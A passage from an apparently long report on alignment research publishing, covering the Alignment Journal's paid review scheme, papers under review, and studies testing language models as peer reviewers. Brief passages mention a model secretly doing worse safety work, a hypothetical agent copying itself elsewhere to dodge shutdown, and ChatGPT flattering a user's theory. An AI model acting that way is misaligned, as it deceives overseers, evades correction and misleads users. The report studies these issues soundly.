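The $850 covers an average of 2.5 reviews at $300 each, plus $100 for one reviewer to write a reviewer abstract, a short public assessment that appears beside the authors' own abstract. If all the reviews were at least satisfactory, an average of $300 implies that about half were excellent. Riedel and colleagues gave these figures before paying anyone or asking the reviewers what they thought of the scheme.

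They noticed that the first reports arrived promptly but that reviewers were slow to answer the authors after the conference. They suggest tying payment to the whole conversation, but acknowledge that the conference deadline may explain the prompt reports just as well. The trial shows that a small organisation could get a set of technical papers reviewed for less than $1,000 per paper, but not whether the money made the reviews better, because no group of unpaid reviewers assessed the same papers.

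### One paper, two abstracts

Abram Demski, whom Hubinger had cited as an admirer of Wentworth's work, contributed *Communication & Trust*, a paper on updateless decision theory (UDT). UDT is closely related to functional decision theory, the subject of the paper Schwarz refereed. An agent with a bad decision theory may want to replace it. For example, someone who follows causal decision theory and expects to meet a blackmailer would like to become the kind of person who refuses to pay. Demski asks when an agent that follows UDT would not want to change itself in this way.

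In his abstract, Demski places the paper in a line of earlier work and objects that the first published proofs on the question relied on strong assumptions. He offers a new attempt, in which an agent's communication with itself at different times acts as a "release valve" for pressures that might otherwise lead it to modify itself. The abstract does not state a theorem.

Daniel Alexander Herrmann wrote and signed the reviewer abstract, which describes two theorems. The first is that, in certain decision problems, an agent using UDT will never strictly prefer to modify itself as long as it trusts itself to follow its own advice. The second gives conditions under which that trust is justified because it is self-fulfilling. Herrmann thinks the more important contribution may be Demski's definition of a "fair" decision problem, in which an agent can be penalised only for its pattern of decisions.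 An agreed definition of fairness might help supply the neutral measure of performance that Schwarz had asked for.

Herrmann also lists caveats. The mathematics is dense, and readers who hope for surprising results may find the proofs "anticlimactic". The framework assumes that copies of an agent can recognise one another and coordinate. It also suits UDT better than some rival decision theories, which makes it less useful for choosing between them. He warns that Demski's theorems, too, rest on strong assumptions, which was Demski's objection to the earlier proofs.

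An outsider learns much more from Herrmann's version, and Herrmann did not write the paper. However, he doesn't say whether he checked the proofs. At NeurIPS, a reviewer's confidence score gives at least some idea of this, and one sentence in a reviewer abstract could give a better one. ODYSSEY reviewers were asked to cover strengths, weaknesses and relations to earlier work in 150 to 500 words, but not to list what they had verified.

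The instructions also told reviewers to describe deficiencies explicitly instead of calling something weak, and to avoid an overall verdict. Authors could ask for changes, and could withdraw the paper if they couldn't agree with the reviewers and editors on the wording. Riedel and colleagues report very little conflict, although these rules could have led reviewers to write bland abstracts. One anonymous reviewer described a result by John Dunbar and the well-known computer scientist Scott Aaronson as "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one.

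### The editors and what they accept

Jess Riedel and colleagues planned the Alignment Journal partly on the basis of this trial. Riedel, a senior research scientist at the company NTT Research, manages it with Dan MacKinlay, formerly of Australia's national science agency. They run operations and strategy, while eight senior editors have authority over scholarly decisions. The board includes Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Andrew Saxe of University College London, Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Google DeepMind, Daniel Murfet of the nonprofit Timaeus, and Vanessa Kosoy, whose *Optimal Predictors* was among the MIRI results that Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016. The board comes close to meeting the first condition set by Shimi's critic. The second concerned the number of great papers that other venues turn away, and nobody has published a count of those.

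The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the Alignment Journal's first year. The Journal also has money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and in-kind support from Riedel's employer. The same small circle of funders supports much of the research the Journal will assess, but the funders do not choose the papers. Authors can appeal to the full editorial board, and a member of the separate advisory board can hear complaints against the editors.

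A paper has to meet three criteria:

- **Correctness.** The proofs, methods and arguments have to be sound, and serious caveats have to appear prominently, in the abstract if necessary.
- **Insight.** The paper has to improve people's principled understanding of intelligent systems. A better benchmark score is not enough.
- **Value.** For at least some alignment researchers, it should be the most valuable thing they could read now.

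The Journal's editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. Theorems, formal frameworks and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong" all qualify. Wentworth and Lorell's theory of natural latents would fit. Harwood and Gillen's counterexamples probably would too, since the editors want more refutations and failed attempts.

The emergent misalignment paper would be harder for the editors to judge. They welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in frontier AI systems, but the effect the paper reports depends heavily on the model and the training data, and nobody has established its cause.

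### How the Journal finds reviewers

In a survey that the Alignment Journal cites, 75% of journal editors said that finding willing reviewers was the hardest part of their job. Besides drawing on its editors' own contacts, the Journal tries three ways of finding them. Authors can suggest reviewers, although an editor will normally invite at most one of them. The Journal uses language models to identify candidates in neighbouring fields. It also lists papers on its website once they pass the editors' first check, and any researcher can volunteer to review one. Editors judge volunteers on their expertise, as they do other reviewers.

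Under the plans of April 2026, reviewers stay anonymous while they discuss the paper with its authors. If the Journal accepts the paper, their names become public by default, and they can also sign the reviewer abstract. If the Journal rejects it, their names stay secret, but the authors can publish the conversation if they think the review was unfair. A lazy or hostile reviewer therefore risks embarrassment either way. Riedel and colleagues concede that a reviewer could still get a good paper rejected without ever being named. If the editors had rejected Demski's paper, no reviewer abstract like Herrmann's would have appeared, so outsiders will see few detailed criticisms of the weakest submissions unless the authors publish them.

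### What a review would earn

The proposed formula for a reviewer's pay in dollars is

$$\text{pay} = q\,(100+20n)+100w+300a.$$

Here $n$ is the number of pages, excluding appendices, and $w$ is how many weeks before the four-week deadline the reviewer submits the report. The quantity $q$ is 1 for an ordinary review and 2 for an excellent one. The last term applies only to the reviewer who writes the reviewer abstract, for whom $a$ is 1.

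The base pay for reviewing a 20-page paper is $500. A standard review that arrives a week early earns another $100, for a total of $600. An excellent review that arrives two weeks early earns $1,000 plus $200 for speed, and writing the reviewer abstract adds $300, for a total of $1,500. Harwood and Gillen spent 20 hours on the natural latents proof, which gives a rough idea of how long a careful check takes. For 20 hours of work, $600 is $30 an hour and $1,500 is $75 an hour.

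The formula rewards careful checking less than it might seem to. A reviewer earns $800 for an ordinary report sent after one week and $1,000 for an excellent one that takes the full four weeks, so three more weeks with the paper are worth $200. Leaving appendices out of the page count is also awkward for a theory journal, because authors often put their proofs there. Riedel and colleagues call the formula a starting point and mention adjusting the page count for long appendices, so these problems are easy to fix.

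They consider an average of $3,000 a paper reasonable because a typical research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce in the United States, including salaries. On those figures, review would add 1.5 to 6%. Their own list of risks is longer than most critics' would be:

- Payment may weaken people's wish to help. They cite a well-known experiment in Israeli day-care centres, where more parents came late once there was a fine for it.
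- Reviewers may quarrel with editors over whether a review was excellent, or suspect that praise pays better than criticism.
- Editors may pay their friends more.
- Other academics may see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money.
- Government employees and many foreign students cannot accept payment. The Journal would offer to give the money to a charity of their choice, which is a weaker incentive.

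Riedel and colleagues say they will change or drop the payments if they do harm. The website still promised pay and a bonus for early reviews when submissions opened. With so few papers at first, though, the editors will find it hard to separate the effect of the money from that of choosing keen reviewers.

### The first submissions

The managing editors had hoped to take submissions as early as April 2026. They first invited selected authors, then opened the Journal to everyone on 22 October. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced the opening that day in *The Alignment Journal*. Their post reached 89 points on LessWrong before anyone commented.

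That day, the Alignment Journal's website listed four papers under review and none published. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three, and two of the papers had none. The site displays each paper's reviewer count beside a button for volunteers. The Journal had by then renamed reviewer abstracts "review summaries" but had not yet published any.

Two of the four papers came from Dovetail, the small research group behind Harwood and Gillen's work. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study how closely an AI system's values have to match human ones. Harwood is one of the four authors. In their simplest model, the world has a finite set of possible states $X$, and people assign each state a value from 0 to 1. Researchers train an AI system and release it if its values differ from the human ones on no more than a share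 $\beta$ of the states. A set of values is "catastrophic" if a system that optimises for it ever more powerfully ends up with the outcome people consider worst. Cross and colleagues prove that if people value some states more than others but consider none of them perfect, catastrophic values can pass the test exactly when

$$\beta \ge \frac{1}{|X|}.$$

A reviewer can reconstruct the argument in a few minutes. A system could copy the human values for every state except the worst, and give that one a value of 1. It would then disagree with people about only one state, but it would rank that state highest. If $\beta$ is smaller than $1/|X|$, the test does not allow even one disagreement. Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two switches and so four states, one of which is a crash. With 20 switches there are more than a million states, and a single error among them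 could be fatal.

The implications for real training are harder to judge, because the theorem shows that disastrous values could pass the test but not that training is at all likely to produce them. Reviewers will have to decide whether that is enough insight for the Journal, and two competent reviewers could easily disagree.

The other Dovetail paper has a single author and funding from a British government research agency. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, builds on an earlier theorem about agents that do nearly as well as possible at a wide range of goals. By watching what such an agent chooses, an outsider can work out the probabilities that govern its surroundings. To estimate how often an action has a certain result, the outsider lets the agent aim for the result to happen either at most $k$ times in $n$ tries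 or more than $k$ times. The agent's first move reveals which outcome it thinks more likely. The value of $k$ at which its choice switches, divided by $n$, is an estimate of the probability.

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. This version requires the agent to achieve more than half the best possible chance of success, a condition his abstract leaves out. Without this condition, an agent could pick one of the two outcomes by tossing a fair coin and then pursue it as well as possible. It would succeed half the time whatever the true probability is, so its choice would carry no information about that probability. The Journal requires authors to give serious caveats due prominence, so a reviewer might well ask Cifuentes to put this one in the abstract. If he did not, the review summary would be a natural place for it.

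### Submitting without an institution

An unaffiliated author pays nothing to publish in the Alignment Journal and can submit in any format. Authors also have a better chance than at most journals of finding reviewers who know the forum literature. But reviewers see who wrote the paper, which could hurt an unknown author, as it did in Huber and colleagues' experiment with a finance paper.

Riedel and colleagues argue that hiding authors' names is hopeless now that most papers appear as preprints and language models can help to guess who wrote them. In machine learning, however, Ibrahim and colleagues found a clear disadvantage for authors from less prestigious institutions only where a preprint had revealed their names, so anonymity still seems to help authors who wait to post their work. The Journal requires a public preprint with the authors' names on it, so its authors cannot wait. Most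 independent safety researchers post their work early anyway, so the rule probably leaves them little worse off than they are now.

Names may also matter differently here, since someone with no institution but a large following on LessWrong could do better than an unknown professor. Volunteer reviewers make the effect harder to predict because they may already like the author or the idea. Self-selected reviewers were also milder in Huber and colleagues' experiment, so an unknown author might benefit from volunteers, but an outside reader should trust their reviews a little less.

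The preprint rule can be an obstacle. Most of the field uses the preprint server arXiv, where a newcomer with no institutional address and no earlier papers needs an endorsement from an established author in the subject, and a researcher who works alone may not know one. The Journal also accepts preprints on SSRN, ECCC, PhilPapers and PsyArXiv, which do not use arXiv's endorsement system, though only some will suit a given paper.

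In October 2025 arXiv announced that its computer science section would take surveys and position papers only after a peer-reviewed journal or conference had accepted them. This would conflict with the Journal's requirement for a preprint before review, but the Journal makes exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server does not allow.

The Journal's limits on subject matter will exclude many more people than the preprint rule. Editors turn away benchmarks, datasets and most evaluations of what models can do or tend to do without sending them for review. They do the same with interpretability results that report what someone found in a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. They would also turn away the imaginary lie-detector paper described at the beginning. Before launch, the managing editors had no plans to publish replications of experiments either.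 A trainee with a few hundred dollars for computing can do all these kinds of work, but the Journal mostly wants work that requires a strong background in mathematics or philosophy.

### Other places to send a paper

For experimental papers, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is often a better choice. It takes submissions all year and hides the authors' names from reviewers. Reviewers mainly judge whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. An independent researcher with a modest but careful result has a fair chance there, although the reviewers may know little about alignment.

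Workshops at the large conferences are quicker and often more sympathetic to safety research. Riedel and colleagues object that workshops filter quality poorly and cost a lot to attend, and that workshop papers do not count as formal publications. But this lets an author get comments at a workshop first and usually still submit the paper to a journal later. Work published in the Alignment Journal cannot be published in another journal or conference.

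Forecasts and policy research fit neither the Alignment Journal nor most machine learning venues. The Unjournal, according to its *Research candidates for evaluation*, commissions and publishes independent evaluations of research in economics, quantitative social science, forecasting and policy, including AI governance. Its founder, David Reinstein, also worked on the plans for the Alignment Journal. Anyone can suggest a paper, but its team decides which ones to evaluate, so an unknown author may still have to persuade the team that the work deserves attention.

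## Tests of language models as reviewers

The Alignment Journal expects to spend about $3,000 on reviewing each paper, and it still has to find the reviewers. A language model can write a review in minutes for less than a dollar. Researchers have tested language-model reviewers in two main ways. Some collect ratings of the reviews from people or from other models. Others plant errors in papers and count how often the reviewer finds them. The ratings are now very favourable, but even the best models miss a substantial share of the planted errors.

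### Better than well-paid experts

The most favourable result comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, October 2026), which compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, with 134 human reviews of 124 academic papers. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gets academics comments on their drafts before they submit to a journal. It pays specialists from other institutions well to review the drafts without seeing the authors' names. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. These reviews are therefore a much tougher comparison than the hurried reviews of a large conference.

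Claude wrote two reviews of each paper, one using the human reviewers' guidelines and the other a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then compared AI and human reviews without knowing which was which, and former editors of major journals did the same for a sample of pairs. The AI reviews won on every criterion by wide margins. They contained no fabricated sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate.

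Judges may still recognise AI prose, and models can prefer text that other models wrote. King and Worthington tried to deal with this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style and checking each review's claims against the manuscript. A bigger limitation is that nobody knew beforehand what was wrong with the papers, so the judges could tell which review was more helpful but not how many serious errors both reviewers had missed. rapidPeer also asks its reviewers to help authors revise, not to decide whether a paper meets a particular standard.

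King and Worthington cite two smaller comparisons with opposite results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing who or what had written them, and preferred those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to the human reviews on five of seven criteria.

### An AI review for 22,977 papers

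In a far larger trial in autumn 2025, the organisers of AAAI-26, an AI conference, added one review by OpenAI's GPT-5 to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The system examined each paper in five stages, covering aspects from its narrative to the correctness of its equations. It could run Python code and search the web, and it criticised and revised its own draft. It did not score papers or replace any human reviewers. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

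Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about a single review, including 2,009 about AI reviews. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The gap was largest for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and for raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). Respondents rated the AI reviews worse on the other three criteria, finding that they overemphasised minor issues more, made more technical errors and gave slightly more unhelpful suggestions.

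Unlike King and Worthington's judges, these respondents knew which reviews were AI-written, and answering was voluntary. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, but they were comparing them with human reviews that could get their papers rejected. Resentment of the human reviews can't fully explain this preference, since authors whose papers were accepted also found the AI reviews more thorough. Among committee members, 49.4% agreed that the AI had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and only 14.0% disagreed. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

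### Planted errors

Biswas and colleagues also tested their system on known flaws. They used a model to plant 783 flaws in copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, one flaw per copy, and ran the system on every copy. It found 63.9% of the flaws, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. The system, which respondents preferred for spotting technical errors, missed about a quarter of the planted errors in correctness and more than half of the flaws concerning a paper's significance.

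*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, November 2025) tested five models on a harder task, finding the passage in a paper that contains an error. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to create 713 flawed papers by rewriting passages in ICML 2025 papers so that a key claim no longer held. GPT-5 did best at finding the errors, but the ten passages it ranked most likely to be faulty included the error only 39.1% of the time, and its top three included it 19.2% of the time.

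Newer models find more errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested models and commercial services between March and June 2026. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro 42, and the commercial service Reviewer3 30. Claude Opus 4.8, whose reviews beat those of the paid experts, caught 52. The two studies used different papers and prompts, but the results suggest that a model can write reviews editors prefer and still miss about half of the errors in a paper.

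Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but pooling the results of different systems found many more. The general-purpose models together caught 91 errors, for roughly $2 a paper, and adding the commercial services raised this to 93. Litvak had introduced all seven of the remaining errors by deleting something. In one paper, he removed the statement that the authors had reported every measure and every exclusion, and no system flagged its absence.

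The main drawback of a pooled review is the time it takes to read. GPT-5.5 alone made 512 comments on the ten papers, and the general-purpose models together made more than 300 per paper, including duplicates. Litvak did not measure how many of these comments were wrong, and he checked only some of the planted errors by hand.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, November 2026) also measured false alarms. The researchers planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints, all newer than the models' training data. They gave each model either one sentence asking for a referee's report or 978 lines of detailed instructions. The table shows the share of errors each model found in the machine learning papers.

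| Model | One-sentence prompt | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% | 51.1% |

An author who asks a chatbot to "review this paper" may therefore get a much weaker check than the same model could provide. Zubeldia and colleagues also built a reviewer, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies with code, computer algebra and a search of the cited papers. In astrophysics, it found the most errors (70.6%), but GPT-5.5 alone found 68.9% with a shorter version of the instructions.

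For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections to clean copies were clearly false. Mathematical objections were much less reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Language models did much of the judging in this study, and a human checked the matching of errors for only one paper.

The lowest detection rates came from older or smaller models. In August 2026, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on submissions to ICLR 2026. The models found 12.1% of 145 planted errors. An added sentence telling them to cross-check the numbers and figures raised this to 22.2%. Providing the figures lowered the detection rate, and half of the reviews written without figures described figures anyway.

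| Test | Papers | Highest share found | Lowest share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | ICML 2025 | 39.1% (GPT-5, ten guesses) | 19.8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten guesses) |
| Biswas and colleagues | AAAI-25 | 63.9% (full GPT-5 system) | 42.9% (single prompt) |
| Alharbi | ICLR 2026 | 22.2% (with cross-checking sentence) | 12.1% (without it) |
| Litvak | Psychology | 71% (GPT-5.5) | 30% (Reviewer3) |
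| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | 70.6% (Skepthical) | 1.1% (OpenReviewer-8B) |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | 81.1% (GPT-5.5) | 1.7% (OpenReviewer-8B) |

Human reviewers do badly on such tests too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises one trial in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and another in which 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. The errors and fields differed, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table. Still, the best models tested probably find more planted errors than a typical unpaid reviewer. Their successors, such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, may well do better, but these tests didn't include them.

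### A useful review that misses the flaw

The imaginary paper about a classifier that detects a language model's lies shows how a review can earn high ratings and still fail. Suppose only the prompts that produced the false answers included an instruction to lie. The classifier may then have learned to detect the instruction rather than the lie, which would make it useless against a model that misleads people without being told to.

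A language-model reviewer might advise her to add error bars, test a second model, compare her method with an earlier detector, choose a more modest title and clarify the labels on the figure that compares activations for true and false answers. This is all good advice, and she would probably rate the review highly, as might a former journal editor. But the review does not mention that her main result could be an artefact, so it would score zero in a planted-error test.

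She could check for the artefact in an afternoon by putting the instruction to lie before true answers she typed in herself. If the classifier labels those answers as lies, it is detecting the instruction. The paper's flaw is that it omits this control, and every system in Litvak's test missed omissions.

A comment about a flawed figure is weak evidence that the reviewer noticed the flaw. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026) tested six models on papers in which a figure contradicted the text. Five mentioned the flawed element in 55.4% of their reviews but diagnosed the contradiction in only 0.83%. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, diagnosed it in 15.3%. The reviews also mentioned sound figures, so a mention did not single out the flawed one.

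### The same paper and a newer model

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) tested whether a model's verdict on a paper is stable. In November 2026, before ICLR 2027 had made its decisions, Guo, an independent researcher, asked twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to rate submissions to the conference. The scale ran from 1 to 4, with 3 and 4 counting as acceptance.

Rerunning the same model changed the accept-or-reject verdict on only one to five papers in samples of 22 to 24. Switching to a newer version changed many more. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, would have accepted 82% of the main sample, while Opus 5.5, from September, would have accepted 12%. Human reviewers favoured acceptance in 31% of their reviews of the same papers. The acceptance rate fell by 52 percentage points between the two Opus versions on 183 randomly chosen submissions, and by 53 points between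 Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 60 submissions. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance in either comparison.

Even when told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. An author who reports that "Claude would accept this paper" therefore tells readers very little, even if the report is honest and names the exact version.

Part of the change came from the criticisms themselves. Guo removed the scores from the reviews, rewrote the criticisms in neutral language and had the models rate the papers from these alone. The rewritten reviews by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. When GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses against 30 of the papers, it found support in the text for 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. Because Opus 5.5 finds more weaknesses with only slightly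 lower accuracy, a long list from it does not necessarily mean that a paper is poor.

The models' rankings of papers were more stable than their verdicts. Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 each estimated where 57 papers stood among all submissions, and their estimates correlated at 0.73. Three newer models agreed with two human reviewers about as well as a third human did, and probably somewhat better. The correlation was 0.44 for Opus 5.5 and 0.23 for the third human, although the uncertainty range for the difference just included zero.

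Weaker models can rate the same papers differently from run to run, even when the model version stays the same. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini rated 11,513 papers from their abstracts three times, and the rankings from different runs had an average correlation of only 0.363. *APRES* (2026) reports that panels of language models can be significantly more consistent than the human committees at NeurIPS. However, panels may be consistent because their models make the same mistakes. In one study described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, nine model judges from seven families were equivalent to about two independent votes.

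This is consistent with Litvak's success with pooling. He counted an error as caught if any system found it, so adding a model could never reduce the number caught. In a vote, several models that miss a real flaw can outvote one that finds it. Someone using several models should therefore read all their objections and check the serious ones instead of averaging their scores.

### Names, wording and invented results

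Alharbi also tested whether authors' affiliations affect the scores, giving the two open models each paper with no names, with prestigious affiliations, and with invented ones resembling small institutions. Qwen's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 out of 10, and Pixtral's were just as close. Affiliation made no difference to error detection either. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had found a strong affiliation bias in language-model reviewers, so the effect may depend on the model or on how researchers test for it. An author can avoid the problem by deleting the title page before asking for a review.

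The effect of a paper's wording on AI reviewers is harder to remove. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) used language models to rewrite 60 ICLR 2026 submissions and compared the AI review scores before and after. For all three reviewer models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5), many more scores rose than fell.

The largest effects come from papers that are both fabricated and persuasive. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment in which language-model reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated submissions. That figure is for the most successful of several strategies and does not describe a real conference. But an author can revise a paper until a model gives it a high score, then report only that score. Readers who don't know the author should give such a score almost no weight, even if the author did not intend to manipulate the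 model.

### When human reviewers use models

A human reviewer may also have used a model to help with the review. The ICML 2026 experiment compared a complete ban on language models with a policy that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish text. Acceptance rates under the two policies differed by half a percentage point, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*.

Neither policy allowed reviewers to have a model assess a paper, so this result does not show whether doing so would make a difference. Many reviewers also broke the rules. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to at least one prohibited use. Detection software classed only 52.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written, though such software often misclassifies polished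 human reviews as model-written.

The experiment is therefore good evidence about the effects of these two policies but much weaker evidence about those of the models. It also gives authors a reason not to treat favourable conference and AI reviews as independent opinions, since the same model may have contributed to both.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies set different tasks. King and Worthington's judges compared reviews by how much they would help an author, while Xi and colleagues required a model to locate the exact passage that invalidated a claim. A review with ten sensible suggestions can do very well on the first measure but fail the second if it misses that passage.

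The choice of model and instructions also affects results a lot. Alharbi's 12.1% and the 81.1% that Zubeldia and colleagues report for GPT-5.5 both come from machine learning papers in 2026. Alharbi's open models were much weaker, and the detailed instructions alone raised GPT-5.5's score by 17 points. The planted errors also differed, so nobody can attribute the whole gap to the models.

Models know the literature better in some fields than in others. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 57.8% of planted citation errors in machine learning but only 18.2% in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 could recognise a misattributed machine learning method from memory. Skepthical, which reads the cited papers, scored about the same in both fields.

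Memory can also distort tests on published papers, because a model that appears to judge quality may partly be recalling which papers did well. Claude Opus 5.5 named the first author of 27 ICLR 2026 papers from their titles alone and gave no wrong names. Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the decided papers that it reported recognising, when Guo would have expected it to accept about five.

A language model's measured ability to judge papers can depend on whether it is asked to rate them or estimate their rank. Guo tested whether GPT-6.1 Sol could tell accepted from rejected ICLR 2026 papers, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The model's ratings scored 0.49, but its estimates of each paper's rank scored 0.66. The ratings did badly because the model gave nearly every paper a 2, including most of the award-winning papers that it did not recognise.

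Results also depend on which quality of a paper the model has to judge. The AAAI-26 system was much better at finding planted errors in correctness than planted errors about significance. Similarly, in written comments at the conference, respondents most often complained that the AI reviews were poor at judging novelty and significance.

### What carries over to safety research

None of these tests focuses on AI safety papers. The machine learning results are the most relevant to experimental work such as the emergent misalignment study. They suggest that a leading model with detailed instructions will find most contradictions between the abstract, tables and text, along with many errors in formulas. Such a check is worth a few dollars to a two-person project, and it would spare human reviewers some tedious work.

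Missing controls are a bigger worry. The most useful request from *Nature*'s referees on the emergent misalignment paper was for a missing comparison with harmless numbers. Litvak's test suggests that models are relatively weak at noticing such gaps, although the errors they missed were omitted disclosures and details in psychology papers. *Tampered ML* (2026) offers a more relevant test. It takes experiments from published machine learning papers, plants one realistic flaw in each design, and has human reviewers confirm that the flaw matters. A safety group could do the same with a few dozen safety papers.

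Access to the underlying work probably matters as much as the choice of model. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites another experiment, in which auditors looked for hidden flaws in research by AI systems. They were right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript, barely better than guessing on a balanced set, and 81.5% of the time when they also had the files from the work. Titotal likewise needed the program behind the AI 2027 forecast to find that the program did not use a curve described in the write-up. An author who wants a serious AI review should supply the code, data and logs, and ask the model to compare them with the paper.

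On theory papers, the best models find many planted mathematical errors but also raise many false objections. The author needs enough mathematics to tell real errors from false objections, or a way to check each objection by computer. Conceptual arguments are even harder for models to review. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2026) tested automatic reviewers on papers with broken logic, and its title summarises the result. Most such benchmarks use papers with data or equations, and there is no standard set of forum essays with known mistakes.

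Using language models to review safety research may also pose a particular problem. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety tasks, with no indication of this in its output.

### What computers check well

Language models are most reliable as reviewers when they can turn a question into a calculation. Zubeldia and colleagues gave the detailed instructions to Claude Opus 4.7 on its own and to the same model in Claude Code, a tool that lets it run programs. On astrophysics papers, the ability to run code raised detection of numerical errors from 79.1% to 91.1%, and of mathematical errors from 55.0% to 71.4%. The model had to be prompted to run code, though. With only the one-sentence request, it read the paper, wrote no programs and found 28.8% of all the errors.

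Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. Skepthical, which has to retrieve them, found 46.7% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%.

A simple script may do better than a language model when people know exactly which flaw to look for. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) tested a language model by having it question medical prediction systems with planted flaws. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A simple script found all 24 flaws, although it was designed for exactly these kinds of flaw and given a list of known risk factors.

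A computer-checked proof offers the strongest guarantee. The author writes the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows from the rules of logic, the stated assumptions and earlier results. The check is the same whether a professor, an unknown amateur or a language model wrote the proof. Lean can also list the assumptions behind a theorem, including any placeholder where the author skipped a step. If the kernel accepts the proof and the list contains nothing suspicious, the formal theorem follows from its assumptions.

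As with Lorell's proof about natural latents, a reviewer still has to check the theorem and its definitions. Suppose a researcher claims to have found conditions under which an AI agent will always accept being switched off. Writing $C(a)$ for "agent $a$ meets the conditions" and $S(a)$ for "agent $a$ accepts shutdown", she proves

$$\forall a\,\bigl(C(a)\Rightarrow S(a)\bigr).$$

If the conditions contradict one another, no agent can meet them. The theorem is then true for the same reason that every living dodo speaks French, and Lean will accept it. A reviewer can guard against this by asking for a second computer-checked proof, that at least one agent meets the conditions:

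$$\exists a\,C(a).$$

No such test exists for the definition of $S$. Suppose the researcher defines "accepts shutdown" as taking no further action once somebody presses the off button. An agent that copies itself to another computer beforehand, and stops when somebody presses the button, fits this definition. Lean would accept the proof, because it is correct for the definition she wrote. A person who understands why anyone would want to switch the agent off has to notice that the copy is still running.

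## Researchers misled by a chatbot's approval

In most tests of language-model reviewers, the model sees a stranger's paper for the first time. Since 2025, many people have relied on a similar-looking but much less reliable review, from the chatbot that helped them develop their theory. They work alone with the chatbot for days or months, it calls the theory important, and the experts they write to don't answer, so the chatbot's approval is the only review the theory gets.

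*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025), a LessWrong post for people in this position, lists the usual signs. The person has not published in the field before. The theory combines several fields, often including AI, physics or consciousness, and uses newly coined terms and words like "recursive" and "emergent". The chatbot may have assured the person that they aren't crazy, or that their doubts show how sound the idea is.

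### Allan Brooks's new mathematics

Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario who had not finished high school, asked ChatGPT about π on 6 May 2025 after watching a video with his son. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that when Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful", and that within 36 messages it was comparing him to the most advanced thinkers in physics and philosophy.

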